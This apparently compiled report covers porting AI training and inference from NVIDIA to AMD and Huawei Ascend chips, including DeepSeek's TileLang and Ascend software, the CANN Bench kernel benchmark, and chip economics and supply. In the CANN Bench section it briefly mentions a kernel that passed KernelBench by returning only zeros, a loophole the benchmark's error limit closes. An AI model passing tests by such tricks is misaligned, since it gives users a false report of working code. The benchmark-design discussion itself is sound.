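Matrix multiplication written with HipKittens, a library for writing fast AMD kernels by hand, had already matched the B200's performance on the MI355X in 2025, so kernels alone should not explain a gap in AgentX that reaches a factor of 20. Much of the gap must come from the software above the kernels, which moves data between chips and memory and decides which request runs where.

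### Training

Training is a stricter test of a port than inference. The kernels have to compute the model's outputs and also the changes to its weights, and a small numerical error can build up over weeks of training.

The best evidence is the October 2026 paper by researchers at Meta and AMD, because Meta trains its recommendation models on MI350Xs at a scale far beyond a demonstration. But part of the gain the paper reports over a direct port came from changes to the models themselves, so a buyer running an existing model unchanged may gain less.

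Recommendation models also need a different balance of hardware from language models, because they spend much of their time looking up stored information about users and items. Meta has ordered a version of AMD's next chip for recommendation models, with half the computing silicon and six stacks of memory instead of twelve. Shan and colleagues call this version terrible for language models and report that Meta's language-model laboratory does not want it. Meta's success in training recommendation models on AMD chips is therefore weak evidence that the chips would work well for training language models.

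AMD has described how it got DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model with 284 billion parameters, to train on the MI355X. The model's 43 layers mix three types of attention, and it chooses among 256 experts for each token. Both features broke assumptions in Megatron-LM, a widely used training program from NVIDIA. Much of the work in a training port can therefore be rewriting the code around the kernels. An AI agent can do this too, but it needs many chips to test the result.

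### Too few chips and tests

Shan and colleagues report that AMD's engineers complain most about a shortage of AMD's own chips. The engineers also lose time when their machines move from one cloud provider to another. AMD was adding 2,000 MI355Xs in July and another 6,000 chips later in the year, which would still leave it with less than a tenth of what NVIDIA has for the same purpose.

Coding agents make the shortage worse. An engineer working on software that runs on several servers used to need a couple of servers for testing. An engineer who runs 12 agents, each with two eight-chip servers, now needs 192 chips. The 2,000 new chips would be enough for about ten such engineers.

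The same shortage holds back automated testing. The most important tests block a change to vLLM or SGLang until it passes. AMD's goal for its July event was to have at least 90% as many blocking tests in vLLM as NVIDIA. It was making good progress until managers took machines away from the team, and it missed the target. AMD's testing of its network cards in Kubernetes, the system most companies use to run inference on large clusters, was at 0% of NVIDIA's level.

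AMD could at least keep more of the chips it makes. It would give up some sales, which may be why its managers have been slow to act.

### Serving one model on many chips

The largest models increasingly run across many servers, and AMD's software is weakest there. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts in each of its main layers, so each chip has to hold 32 of them when the model runs on eight chips, but only four when it runs on 64. Holding fewer experts leaves more memory for the KV cache, which lets the system handle more users at once. NVIDIA reports that spreading the experts more widely raised the throughput of each chip by up to 2.28 times on a later DeepSeek model.

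The chips then have to exchange data for every token. If the operator also processes prompts and generates answers on separate machines, the KV cache has to move between them. For a prompt of 8,192 tokens on DeepSeek-R1, the cache is about 290 megabytes. A delay at any of these steps delays the answer.

AMD has working versions of all these techniques but often cannot combine them. By July 2026 it had run some models across four servers. One configuration for a Kimi model crashed with a memory fault, and another worked only with a standard speed-up switched off. In AgentX, running DeepSeek V4 Pro on two groups of AMD chips instead of one raised throughput only slightly and made users wait much longer for the first word.

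NVIDIA also had a head start of about two years. Public software for its chips had combined these techniques since early 2024, and AMD's first public version came in January 2026. Only five or six engineers at AMD write most of the communication library that makes this combination possible. Agents could ease this shortage of engineers, since a small team can now get through far more code with them, but only if the team has enough servers for the agents to use.

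### A new instruction set in the MI455X

Anthropic tested the MI355X but has mostly ordered the MI455X, which needs different kernels because it has a different instruction set and runs threads in groups of 32 instead of 64. NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, has instructions very similar to those of the B200's generation, so NVIDIA can reuse more of its tuned code.

In July, AMD's public software for the MI455X was far from ready. PyTorch could be built for the chip, but nobody was testing it automatically, and some of the most important kernels were missing. SGLang's developers published a nightly version without testing it. None of the main programs could yet spread a model's experts across many MI455Xs. Kernels were arriving fast, with well over a hundred proposed changes since the spring, but AMD or its developers closed about a quarter of them without using them.

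If Claude really can produce a set of kernels in three days, a new instruction set is a much smaller setback than it was when the same work took months. The new chip also resembles NVIDIA's H100 more closely than the MI355X does. For example, it has a dedicated unit for moving tiles out of main memory, which the MI355X lacks. Porting from CUDA could therefore become easier in the long run, even though AMD has to replace much of its own code first.

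### NVIDIA's response

NVIDIA can use the same agents and has more chips for them to test on, so the agents help AMD catch up only where AMD's software has more room for improvement than NVIDIA's. That was clearly true for Kimi K2.5 and is probably still true for MiniMax M3.

In March 2026, NVIDIA also announced a system that adds chips designed by Groq to its racks, to speed up part of how AI models generate answers. Rivals would have to match this combined system as well as NVIDIA's individual accelerators.

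NVIDIA has become more helpful to AMD in one respect. In 2025, NVIDIA told SemiAnalysis that it would not help AMD keep up with changes to NVIDIA's communication library. A year later, the maintainers of NIXL, NVIDIA's library for moving the KV cache between machines, said they would accept code from AMD. They merged AMD's first contribution on 4 June 2026, after checking that it did not affect NVIDIA's chips. AMD no longer has to maintain its own copy of NIXL. NVIDIA probably loses little by accepting AMD's code, but doing so removes one drawback of using AMD chips.

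### Has the advantage moved?

Shan and colleagues write that AI agents make CUDA less important, because a small team can now do work that used to take a large one. This seems to conflict with their other claim, that NVIDIA's "moat", the advantage that protects it from competitors, has moved from kernels on a single server to inference across many servers.

Both claims fit the evidence. With agents, it takes much less work to get a model running on AMD chips, and sometimes to make it fast. AgentX shows that the remaining problem is largely the software that joins chips, memory and requests together. Agents should be able to improve that too, since it is also software, but progress will be slower than with kernels because each test takes several servers instead of one chip and a fault may appear only under a particular load.

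SemiAnalysis once gave AMD no chance of closing the gap. In July 2026 it said AMD had a great chance, provided that the company finds enough chips for its developers and solves the production problems with its Helios racks. Given the August results, that forecast looks a little optimistic for buyers who rely on public software. It is more convincing for a laboratory such as Anthropic, which has its own serving software and engineers and could set aside thousands of chips for its agents.

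What remains of NVIDIA's advantage is also easier for AMD to buy. AMD could not have bought ten years of CUDA code and developers' habits at any price, but it could set aside more of its own chips for development. Ten times the 8,000 development chips it was adding in 2026 would be 80,000, or about 14% of the number in Anthropic's order. Holding back that many from customers would be painful but possible.

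## Moving AI work to Huawei's Ascend chips

AMD designed its kernel language to resemble CUDA, so a developer who moves to AMD can start by translating existing code. Huawei's Ascend chips divide the work so differently that a CUDA kernel usually needs a new design. Many Chinese developers have to move to Ascend anyway, because US export controls keep NVIDIA's best chips from them. DeepSeek, the best known of these developers, was serving one of its models to customers on Ascend chips by December 2026, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). It still seems to train its models mainly on NVIDIA chips.

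### How an Ascend chip divides the work

On an NVIDIA chip, any thread can load data and do arithmetic, and when one group of threads is waiting for data, the chip switches to another. An Ascend chip instead splits the work among specialised units, which the earlier softmax kernel had to coordinate. Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CANN Bench*, list six units in the Ascend 910B2, three of which are memory transfer engines, or MTEs:

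- **Cube** multiplies matrices.
- **Vector** does the other arithmetic, such as additions, exponentials and sums.
- **MTE1** feeds the cube unit with blocks of numbers from a buffer on the chip.
- **MTE2 and MTE3** carry data between main memory and the vector unit's buffer.
- **FixP** writes the cube unit's results back to main memory. It can do simple final steps on the way, such as replacing negative numbers with zero.

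The chip has 24 copies of this set. Since the six units can all run at once, a kernel could in principle finish as soon as its busiest unit does. Suppose one tile needs 10 microseconds of matrix multiplication, 6 of vector arithmetic and 8 of data movement. A kernel that overlaps them perfectly takes 10 microseconds per tile, while one that does them one after another takes 24 and runs at 42% of the possible speed, even though it still gives the right answer.

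Attention is harder to overlap because its steps depend on each other. The cube unit calculates how relevant each earlier word is, the vector unit applies softmax to those scores, and the cube unit uses the result in a second multiplication. To avoid idle time, the cube unit has to start on the next tile's scores while the vector unit processes the current ones. On NVIDIA chips, the fastest kernels need similar planning, but on Ascend chips even simple kernels need it.

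Speed also depends on the shape of the data. The transfer engines reach full speed only when the length of each row is a multiple of 512 bytes, or 256 16-bit numbers. With rows of 1,021 numbers, the engines move the leftover part separately and more slowly, so a kernel that is fast with rows of 1,024 can be slow with rows of 1,021.

### What CANN provides

CANN is the layer between these units and PyTorch. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes its main parts: a runtime that starts kernels and manages memory, a library of ready-made kernels, a compiler that prepares a model's whole sequence of operations, and a communication library called HCCL. NVIDIA's counterpart to HCCL is NCCL. Huawei's PyTorch add-on, torch_npu, turns each PyTorch operation into a call to a CANN kernel.

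On NVIDIA chips, PyTorch's own compiler can also write a new kernel while the program runs, for example by merging several small operations into one. Yu found no equivalent in the software that serves language models on Ascend. If the library lacks a suitable kernel, the chip runs the operations one by one. A missing kernel therefore hurts performance more on Ascend than on NVIDIA, and an AI model that can write one is more useful there.

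### Liang Wenfeng's argument

In May 2026 Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, spoke to investors for nearly four hours. A transcript leaked in July (Feng, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, 2026). An investor in DeepSeek confirmed to 李 and 温 that the transcript was genuine, but the company did not answer their questions (*梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, 2026).

Liang told the investors that CUDA's advantage was crumbling fast. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) gives three reasons from the transcript. AI can now write the code a new chip needs. DeepSeek's kernel language, TileLang, makes it quick to rewrite NVIDIA's whole collection of kernels. And more money is now spent on chips for computing than on chips for games, so the two no longer need to be tied together. CUDA originally spread through gaming cards, so the last reason is more about how NVIDIA built its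 lead than how hard it is to leave CUDA.

Liang expected it to be clear within a year that software was no obstacle for Chinese chips. According to 凤凰网科技's summary, the bottleneck was how many chips the factories could make. DeepSeek then had computing power equal to about 20,000 NVIDIA H-series chips, most of it added in the previous month or two. Training a model as large as the biggest in the world would take 50,000 NVIDIA GB300s or 200,000 Huawei Ascend 950s, not counting chips for research.

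Those numbers mean that four Huawei chips do the work of one NVIDIA chip. Liang acknowledged this directly and added that Huawei was two years behind, but he thought a large Ascend 950 system could replace NVIDIA's GB200 or GB300 at a somewhat higher price.

Liang was raising money and had good reason to reassure investors that DeepSeek could manage without NVIDIA. He also told them that buying NVIDIA cards was a better use of the company's cash than leaving it in the bank, and that buying Ascend 950s was partly meant to help Huawei improve its software, which suggests the software still needed work. Still, DeepSeek was about to spend a lot of money on Huawei's chips, so the argument is more credible from Liang than it would be from Huawei.

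### One TileLang program, several chips

TileLang began at Peking University, and DeepSeek developed it for production use. Programmers write kernels in a language close to Python, specifying how to cut the matrices into tiles, which of the chip's memories each tile goes in, how to divide the tiles among the cores, and how many tiles to load ahead of time. 雷峰网's *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！* reports that a matrix multiplication that takes over 500 lines in CUDA takes about 30 in TileLang.

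The compiler has a shared part that handles the program in the same way for every chip, and a separate back end for each type of chip. The back end works in four stages:

1. It translates each tile operation into the chip's own operations. A multiplication becomes a tensor-core instruction on an NVIDIA chip and a matrix operation in AscendC on an Ascend.
2. It fills in the chip's specifications in a standard format.
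3. It runs a series of optimisations written for that chip.
4. It produces two programs, one for the ordinary processor, which schedules the work, and one for the accelerator, which does it.

When a kernel specifies that three tiles should be in progress at once, the compiler on Ascend has to arrange the transfers and waiting that a programmer would otherwise write by hand. Supporting a new chip means writing a new back end, while the shared part stays the same. By September 2026, TileLang officially supported chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Apple as well as the Ascend 950. Separate projects supported several other Chinese chips, including those from Moore Threads and Hygon.

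Shorter programs also give an AI model fewer chances to make mistakes, which is why AscendCraft had its model write in a simplified language first. Combining TileLang with AI-written code should therefore work better than using either alone.

A TileLang programmer still chooses tile sizes and memory locations, and choices that suit an H100 may not suit an Ascend 950, so 雷峰网's promise that one set of code can run on every chip needs qualification. DeepSeek says that every TileLang kernel it uses in training has a corresponding fast version on Ascend, which suggests that it wrote or tuned many of the Ascend versions separately. 雷峰网's speed comparisons, in which TileLang matches NVIDIA's own cuBLAS library, are from NVIDIA and AMD chips, so they are weak evidence of how good the newer Ascend back end is.

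### The software DeepSeek released

On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek published six pieces of software for Ascend. Each corresponds to something it had already released for NVIDIA chips, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek开源昇腾基础组件* (2026).

| Module | What it does | Part of the CUDA lock-in it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| TileLang for Ascend | Turns TileLang programs into Ascend kernels | Language and compiler |
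| DeepGEMM | Multiplies matrices | Libraries |
| DeepEP | Moves data between large numbers of chips | Communication |
| TileKernels | Does vector arithmetic and reads and writes memory | Libraries |
| FlashMLA | Computes sparse attention, in which the model uses only some of the earlier text | Libraries |
| DeepSelect | Picks items out of large sets of data | Libraries |

DeepSelect probably matters most for sparse attention, where the model first selects the parts of the text to use. FlashMLA then computes attention over only those parts, which saves a lot of computation on long prompts.

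The set covers most of what a large language model needs, including communication, which AMD found very hard. It has no debugger or profiler, so developers still depend on Huawei's tools to find out why a kernel is slow or wrong.

DeepSeek claims in the announcement that the modules came close to the hardware's limit in several important tests. The passages that 龙 quotes in *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限* don't include the names of the tests or how close the modules came. Because the code is public, anyone with an Ascend 950 can measure this, so DeepSeek would be unwise to exaggerate much.

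*DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件* (杨, 2026) reproduces much of the announcement, in which DeepSeek thanks Huawei's engineers for their unreserved support. The two companies optimised computation and communication together and worked on a system that links 128 Ascend 950s. By Liang's ratio, this system would do about as much work as 32 NVIDIA chips, less than half as much as a 72-chip NVIDIA rack.

The announcement is good evidence for the part of Liang's argument about TileLang, but much weaker evidence for the part about AI, because it doesn't mention how much of the code AI models wrote. DeepSeek also had help that ordinary customers would not get, though they can now use the results.

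### Testing AI-written kernels on Ascend

Gao and colleagues, who work at Huawei, built CANN Bench to measure how well AI agents write kernels for the Ascend 910B2. It has 53 kernels in four levels, with 20 public test cases for each.

| Level | Kernels | Units needed | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Vector | Sigmoid, GELU |
| 2 | 16 | Vector, in several steps | Softmax, cross-entropy loss |
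| 3 | 21 | Vector and cube | Convolution, grouped matrix multiplication |
| 4 | 8 | Vector and cube, closely coordinated | Sparse attention, LSTM |

An agent that does well on the first two levels but badly on the third probably has trouble with the cube unit, so separate scores for each level are more useful than a single average.

The standard for speed is a limit calculated from the chip's specifications. For each of the six units, Gao and colleagues work out how long the unit would take at its peak rate. The slowest one sets the time for the kernel, and they then look for the tile sizes and schedule that make this time as short as possible:

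T_limit = min over designs of (max over units of t_unit)

This extends the roofline limit, which accounts for only arithmetic and main memory. Data movement sets the limit in 63% of the test cases, vector arithmetic in 26% and matrix multiplication in 11%. An agent optimizing an Ascend kernel for speed should therefore usually start with data movement.

The score for speed uses SOL-ExecBench's formula with Huawei's existing version as the baseline, so matching that version earns 0.5. Gao and colleagues then combine speed with the other two requirements. A kernel earns 20 points if it compiles, and the rest depends on the share of test cases in which it gives the right answer. With s as the average speed score, a kernel that is right in every case gets

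20 + 30 + 50s

Matching Huawei's own version throughout therefore earns 75 points, and reaching the limit earns 100.

The tests avoid several of the weaknesses described earlier. At least half of the public cases have rows that do not fit the 512-byte rule, many of them with prime lengths, so a kernel that mishandles the last few numbers should fail. Inputs range from all zeros to the largest numbers the format can hold. The main error limit is relative to the size of the correct answer, which mostly closes the loophole that let a kernel pass KernelBench by returning only zeros. Another 80 cases for each kernel stay hidden on Huawei's server.

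Gao and colleagues published no scores for any agent, and their public leaderboard had not opened when the paper appeared. The best available figure is the 71.39 that Chen and colleagues' system scored on the 53 kernels. If they used the standard scoring, that is slightly below the 75 given for matching Huawei. Had every kernel been correct, the average speed score would have been about 0.43. Some were probably wrong, in which case the correct ones had a higher average.

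Other tests have produced similar results. Gao and colleagues cite EvoKernel, a system that remembers which approaches worked. It raised the share of correct kernels from leading AI models from 11% to 83% on an Ascend version of KernelBench. They also cite AscendOptimizer, which made 127 of Huawei's kernels 1.19 times as fast on average. AscendGYM showed that newer models do better when they start from working code.

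Liang's claim that AI can write the code therefore looks right for individual kernels, though until recently AI-written kernels were not much better than Huawei's own. CANN Bench also has gaps that matter for DeepSeek. It covers the 910B2 but not the newer 950, and does not yet include the 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats that recent models use to save memory.

### What went wrong on sixteen Ascend 910s

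Yu, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, ran two large models on 16 Ascend 910 chips, and kernels caused only some of the problems. One was a compressed version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which graded the answers of 20 other language models. The other combined DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a component that reads images. Both ran on vLLM-Ascend, a version of the vLLM serving program for Huawei's chips.

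| Problem | Main cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels tried to access invalid memory addresses and crashed the server | Kernels | Automatic restarts |
| The fast way of running a whole model was experimental | Compiler | Ran the image model one operation at a time |
| The serving program crashed or gave wrong results with some combinations of features | Framework | Twelve patches |
| Two methods for sharing work between chips failed with image inputs | Communication and framework | Turned them off |
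| Predicting extra tokens ahead of time was unreliable | Framework, made worse by kernel faults | Safest to turn it off |
| Throughput peaked at about four streams of requests | Kernel library and scheduling | Limited the number of streams |
| Error messages rarely identified the cause | Tools | Outside monitoring |

Most of the twelve patches fixed ordinary programming mistakes. In one case, the serving program set aside memory for sparse attention only if the model was labelled text-only. The image model started normally and then crashed on its first real request.

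A more dangerous fault gave wrong answers without crashing. The image model needs about 540 gigabytes, and a limit on how its attention could be split restricted each stage to eight chips. Yu therefore divided the model into two stages of eight chips each. DeepSeek's design passes several parallel versions of its intermediate results from layer to layer. The software merged these versions at the boundary between the stages and then made identical copies for the second stage, which erased their differences. Nobody had noticed because the standard setup used only one stage.

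After the repairs, the image model scored 57.8% on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with pictures. That matched or exceeded its score with the original software, so Yu's repaired port was correct.

An AI agent could plausibly have written all twelve patches, given access to the chips and a trustworthy version of the model to compare with. The kernel crashes would be harder to fix. They appeared and disappeared as the load changed, and the chip reported little more than an error number and an invalid address. Agents do much better when they can see what went wrong, so poor error messages make the method Liang is relying on less effective.

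The limit of four streams is the most worrying result for anyone paying for the chips. With six streams, dozens of requests were waiting and each stream ran at roughly a fifth of its earlier speed. These were rough measurements of a working service, and the limit would differ for other models and request lengths.

Yu tested demanding models on older chips with one version of one serving program, so a simpler model would probably cause fewer problems. The study is still a useful guide for customers who rely on public software. Yu concludes that engineering work costs these customers more than the hardware does, whereas Liang thinks supply is the constraint. Both could have been right in mid-2026, because DeepSeek had excellent engineers and wanted a huge number of chips, while Yu had 16 chips and an unreliable serving program.

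### DeepSeek's service on the Ascend 950

By December, DeepSeek was using Ascend 950s for a substantial part of its V4.1 Flash traffic, and it had published DeepInfer, the program it uses to do so. DeepInfer includes kernels, communication, memory management and scheduling, which covers most of the areas where Yu had trouble. Its licence lets other companies use it commercially.

DeepSeek also released figures from two hours of operation. Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens of input, and the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds. The system then produced about 138 tokens a second for each stream.

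Most of the input came from the cache, which explains the short wait. Reading 98,000 tokens from scratch in 277 milliseconds would mean processing about 350,000 a second for a single request. A speed of 138 tokens a second is fast for the user, but a server can reach it by handling few users at once. Without each chip's total throughput, nobody can calculate the cost per token or compare it with NVIDIA's.

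DeepInfer also runs on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. An outsider with both kinds of chip could run the same model on each, using closely related software, and measure the difference. That would be a much better test than comparing DeepSeek's figures with results from another program.

For inference, the service is strong evidence for Liang's prediction. It appeared about seven months after the talk and handles long prompts from real customers. But DeepSeek designed the model, wrote the serving software and had Huawei's help. A company with a different model could reuse much of DeepInfer but would still have to write and test whatever else its own model needs.

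### Which models have trained on Ascend?

Reports about DeepSeek and Huawei often confuse running a model with training it. The September announcement is easy to misread this way because it says TileLang supplied most of the kernels for training the V4 models. DeepSeek had first shown that TileLang worked on NVIDIA's chips, and 雷峰网 reports that DeepSeek wrote the V3 and V4 training code for NVIDIA's hardware. An Ascend version of every training kernel makes training on Ascend possible, but does not show that DeepSeek has trained a model that way.

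| Model | Inference on Ascend | Training on Ascend |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 models | Yes, from April 2026 | Not reported; DeepSeek first wrote the training code for NVIDIA |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Yes, in production on the Ascend 950 | Not reported |
| BitCPM-CANN | Not reported | Yes |

In April, 每日经济新闻 reported that DeepSeek's V4 models could run on chips from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese company. A month later, it reported that the startup ModelBest and Tsinghua University had released BitCPM-CANN, a model meant to run on a user's own device. Each of its weights can take only three values. The model shows that training on Ascend chips works, though at a far smaller scale than that of DeepSeek's models.

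*SLAI T-Rex* trains DeepSeek's models on the Ascend 910C, which is closer to what DeepSeek needs. DeepSeek would have to train a new flagship model this way, and it would lose months if a run failed.

To train on Ascend, DeepSeek has to replace every call to NVIDIA's cuBLAS and NCCL libraries and test each of its own kernels on the new chip. DeepGEMM and DeepEP should cover a good part of this work. Making communication between chips reliable is harder. Thousands of chips have to combine their changes to the model's weights at every step, and HCCL, Huawei's counterpart to NCCL, differs from it in commands, speed and failure handling. 雷峰网 (Leiphone) warns that a small mistake in this communication could spoil a whole training run without any error message.

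DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on more Chinese chips was a major priority, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. He reportedly expected Huawei to start delivering chips for this as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. He also reportedly called the effort one of the company's biggest bets and said it had to succeed.

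雷峰网, citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek is spending $2.56 billion on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for a data centre in Inner Mongolia, mostly for inference rather than training. Even if DeepSeek used them all for training, 160,000 would be fewer than the 200,000 that Liang said the largest models require.

Liang's argument is therefore still unproven for training. AI-written code and TileLang have probably removed much of the work of writing kernels. But DeepSeek needs thousands of chips to find out whether the complete system can run for weeks without corrupting the model, so a shortage of chips also delays the software.

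### When an Ascend chip pays for itself

A slower chip can still be the better purchase if it is cheap enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a company in China rents out computing power, earning 118 yuan an hour from an Ascend 950 and 318 yuan an hour from an NVIDIA GB200. The Ascend would pay for itself in 11.4 months and the GB200 in 18.4 months.

In this example, the Ascend's seven-month advantage comes entirely from the price of the chips. The GB200 earns 2.7 times as much per hour, so it can take longer to pay back only if it costs more than 2.7 times as much. If running costs take the same share of income for both chips, the figures imply that a GB200 costs about

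(318 × 18.4) / (118 × 11.4) ≈ 4.3 times

as much as an Ascend 950 in China. Export controls make NVIDIA's chips hard to get there, which can push up their price. The price of the GB200 would have to fall by 38% for the two chips to pay back equally fast. So if scarcity adds more than about 60% to the normal price, NVIDIA's chip would be the better investment in an open market.

Liang expected Huawei's system to cost somewhat more than NVIDIA's for the same performance. At his ratio of four Ascend 950s to one GB200, the four Ascends would then cost more than the GB200, and the Ascend's advantage would be smaller than in this example.

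Payback time also doesn't account for how long a chip stays useful. Liang told investors to expect five years of use from an NVIDIA card and at most three from a Huawei one, because older Huawei chips would use too much electricity for the work they do. At a constant income, the Ascend in the example would earn back its cost 3.2 times in three years and the GB200 3.3 times in five. Income will fall as better chips arrive, which favours the chip with the faster payback, but the Ascend's advantage is still smaller than the seven-month difference in payback time suggests.

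Huawei could also take some of that advantage by raising its prices. Better software makes each Ascend chip worth more to its buyer, and Huawei can charge for that while the chips are scarce. In September, 华尔街见闻, the news site that published 龙's article, carried a report that Huawei, Cambricon and others had raised the prices of their AI chips, by 20% to 50% within two months for some products. In the example, a 50% increase on the Ascend 950 would lengthen its payback from 11.4 months to about 17.

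## What better software cannot make up for

Better kernels get more work out of each chip, but they cannot add chips or raise a chip's peak speed. Chinese developers are short of chips, and the chips Huawei can make are slow by NVIDIA's standards, so they may remain far behind even with excellent software.

### Number, speed and utilisation

A developer's useful computing power is the product of three numbers:

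useful computing power = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Porting software and tuning kernels change only utilisation, which cannot exceed 100%. If a company with 10,000 chips raises its utilisation from 20% to 35%, it gets 1.75 times as much useful computing power, as if it had bought another 7,500 chips. But another 1.75-fold gain would require 61% utilisation, which would be exceptional for a whole training run, and a third would require 107%, which is impossible.

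A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. NVIDIA's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit ones. A developer can therefore get a higher peak by switching to smaller numbers, but only if the chip's hardware can process them faster.

Generating text depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed, so it leaves much of a chip's peak arithmetic speed unused. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's NVIDIA H800 chips each generated an average of 1,850 tokens a second with its V3 and R1 models. These models use 37 billion parameters for each token, at roughly two operations per parameter, so each chip was doing about 137 trillion operations a second. That is 7% of the chip's 8-bit peak, and better kernels alone could not bring it near 100%.

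### How DeepSeek worked around the H800

DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, is the best-known case of software making up for a restricted chip, the H800, which NVIDIA made to comply with US export rules. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that the H800 resembles the H100 but has slower 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training hardly uses, and a slower NVLink, the connection between chips in the same server (400 gigabytes a second instead of 900).

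That cut hurt because V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. During training, DeepSeek spread the 256 experts in each main layer over 64 chips in eight servers, and each token had to reach eight of those experts. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that communication took about as long as computation. If the chips had done one after the other, they would have been idle about half the time.

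DeepSeek dealt with this in several ways:

- **Fewer journeys.** The model sends each token to experts in at most four servers. Each server receives one copy over the slow network between servers, and NVLink passes it on to the right chips.
- **Reserved compute units.** DeepSeek set aside 20 of the H800's 132 small processors to move data. This gave up 15% of the chip's processors, whose tensor cores then sat idle.
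- **Custom instructions.** Engineers wrote parts of the communication kernels in PTX, NVIDIA's low-level language, and tuned the size of each transfer so that moving data interfered less with the arithmetic.
- **Overlap.** A scheduling method called DualPipe pairs two pieces of work, so that one computes while the other communicates. It hid nearly all of the communication time.
- **8-bit arithmetic.** Most matrix multiplications used 8-bit numbers, which doubled the peak speed. The H800's tensor cores keep only about 14 bits when they add up 8-bit products, and in one test with sums of 4,096 products the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek therefore moved the running totals into 32-bit registers after every 128 products.

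The full training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s. The main stage took 2.664 million of those and lasted about 54 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the total comes to $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

These figures allow a rough estimate of utilisation. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training took about 250 billion operations per token, and the model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Dividing the total operations by the time gives about 386 trillion operations a second for each chip, which is 39% of the 16-bit peak or 20% of the 8-bit peak. So a very good team that tuned everything for one chip still got well under half of its specified peak.

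V3's cost was low partly because it needed less arithmetic. Meta's Llama model with 405 billion parameters needs 2,448 billion operations per training token, nearly ten times as many as V3. But anyone can adopt a design that needs less arithmetic, including laboratories with far more chips.

The restriction on the H800 was also unusually easy to work around. NVIDIA had slowed the chip's communication, and DeepSeek could make up for that by running communication and computation at the same time. It could not have made up for slower arithmetic in the same way. It also could not do anything about the number of chips. Its network design could have connected 16,384 of them, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000.

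DeepSeek's work also tied it more closely to NVIDIA. Writing PTX avoids the CUDA C++ language, but PTX runs only on NVIDIA's chips. The split between 20 processors for communication and 112 for computing suits only the H800. To use Ascend chips, DeepSeek had to build new versions of its communication and multiplication software with Huawei's help.

### Ascend against NVIDIA, chip for chip

The most detailed recent comparison comes from Epoch AI, a research group. This table combines its 2026 figures with Huawei's plans for the next Ascend:

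| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Ascend 960DT | NVIDIA B300 | NVIDIA Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Early 2026 | Late 2026 | Early 2027 | On sale | Late 2026 |
| Peak 4-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 13,500 | 35,000 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 128 | 144 | 288 | 288 | 288 |
| Memory speed (terabytes a second) | 1.6 | 4 | 9.6 | 8 | 22 |
| Link to other chips, one way (terabytes a second) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

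The 960DT's memory figures come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Its arithmetic speed is the figure Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives for the Ascend 960 series, so the finished chip may differ.

Huawei is furthest behind in arithmetic. The B300 is 6.75 times as fast as either of Huawei's 950 chips on 4-bit numbers, and on 8-bit numbers a 950 is half as fast as the H100, which NVIDIA began shipping in 2022. In memory speed, the B300 is only twice as fast as the 950DT. Liang Wenfeng's estimate that four Huawei chips do the work of one NVIDIA chip falls between the B300's leads of 2 and 6.75 times, which seems reasonable for a mixture of work.

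The 950DT may be competitive on price for generating text. Epoch AI assumes that it costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar, though the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. Nobody has published a firm price for the 950DT, so this comparison is rough.

Huawei has made the 950 easier to program than its predecessors. In the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025), a Huawei chairman, says the chip can run many separate threads, as NVIDIA's chips do, and can fetch data in pieces of 128 bytes instead of 512. Both changes should raise utilisation on irregular work and make porting from CUDA simpler. They also take up space on the chip that Huawei could have used for more arithmetic.

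Epoch AI expects the gap in peak speed to grow to about 17.5 times in 2027, which appears to be Rubin's 35,000 divided by the 950's 2,000. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has since brought its next training chip forward by three quarters. If the 960DT arrives on time and at its planned speed, the gap will be closer to nine times, which is still wider than the gap between the 950 and the B300.

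### How many chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips, up from 800,000 in 2025, and NVIDIA will produce 5.9 million chips. In total peak speed, Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s and NVIDIA's 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce about a quarter as many chips as NVIDIA but less than 4% as much computing power.

Two shortages limit Huawei. The more urgent one is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. NVIDIA gets its HBM from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, all based outside China, and the US restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024. Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks by then, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026.

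| Chip | Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 | Where the memory comes from |
|---|---|---|
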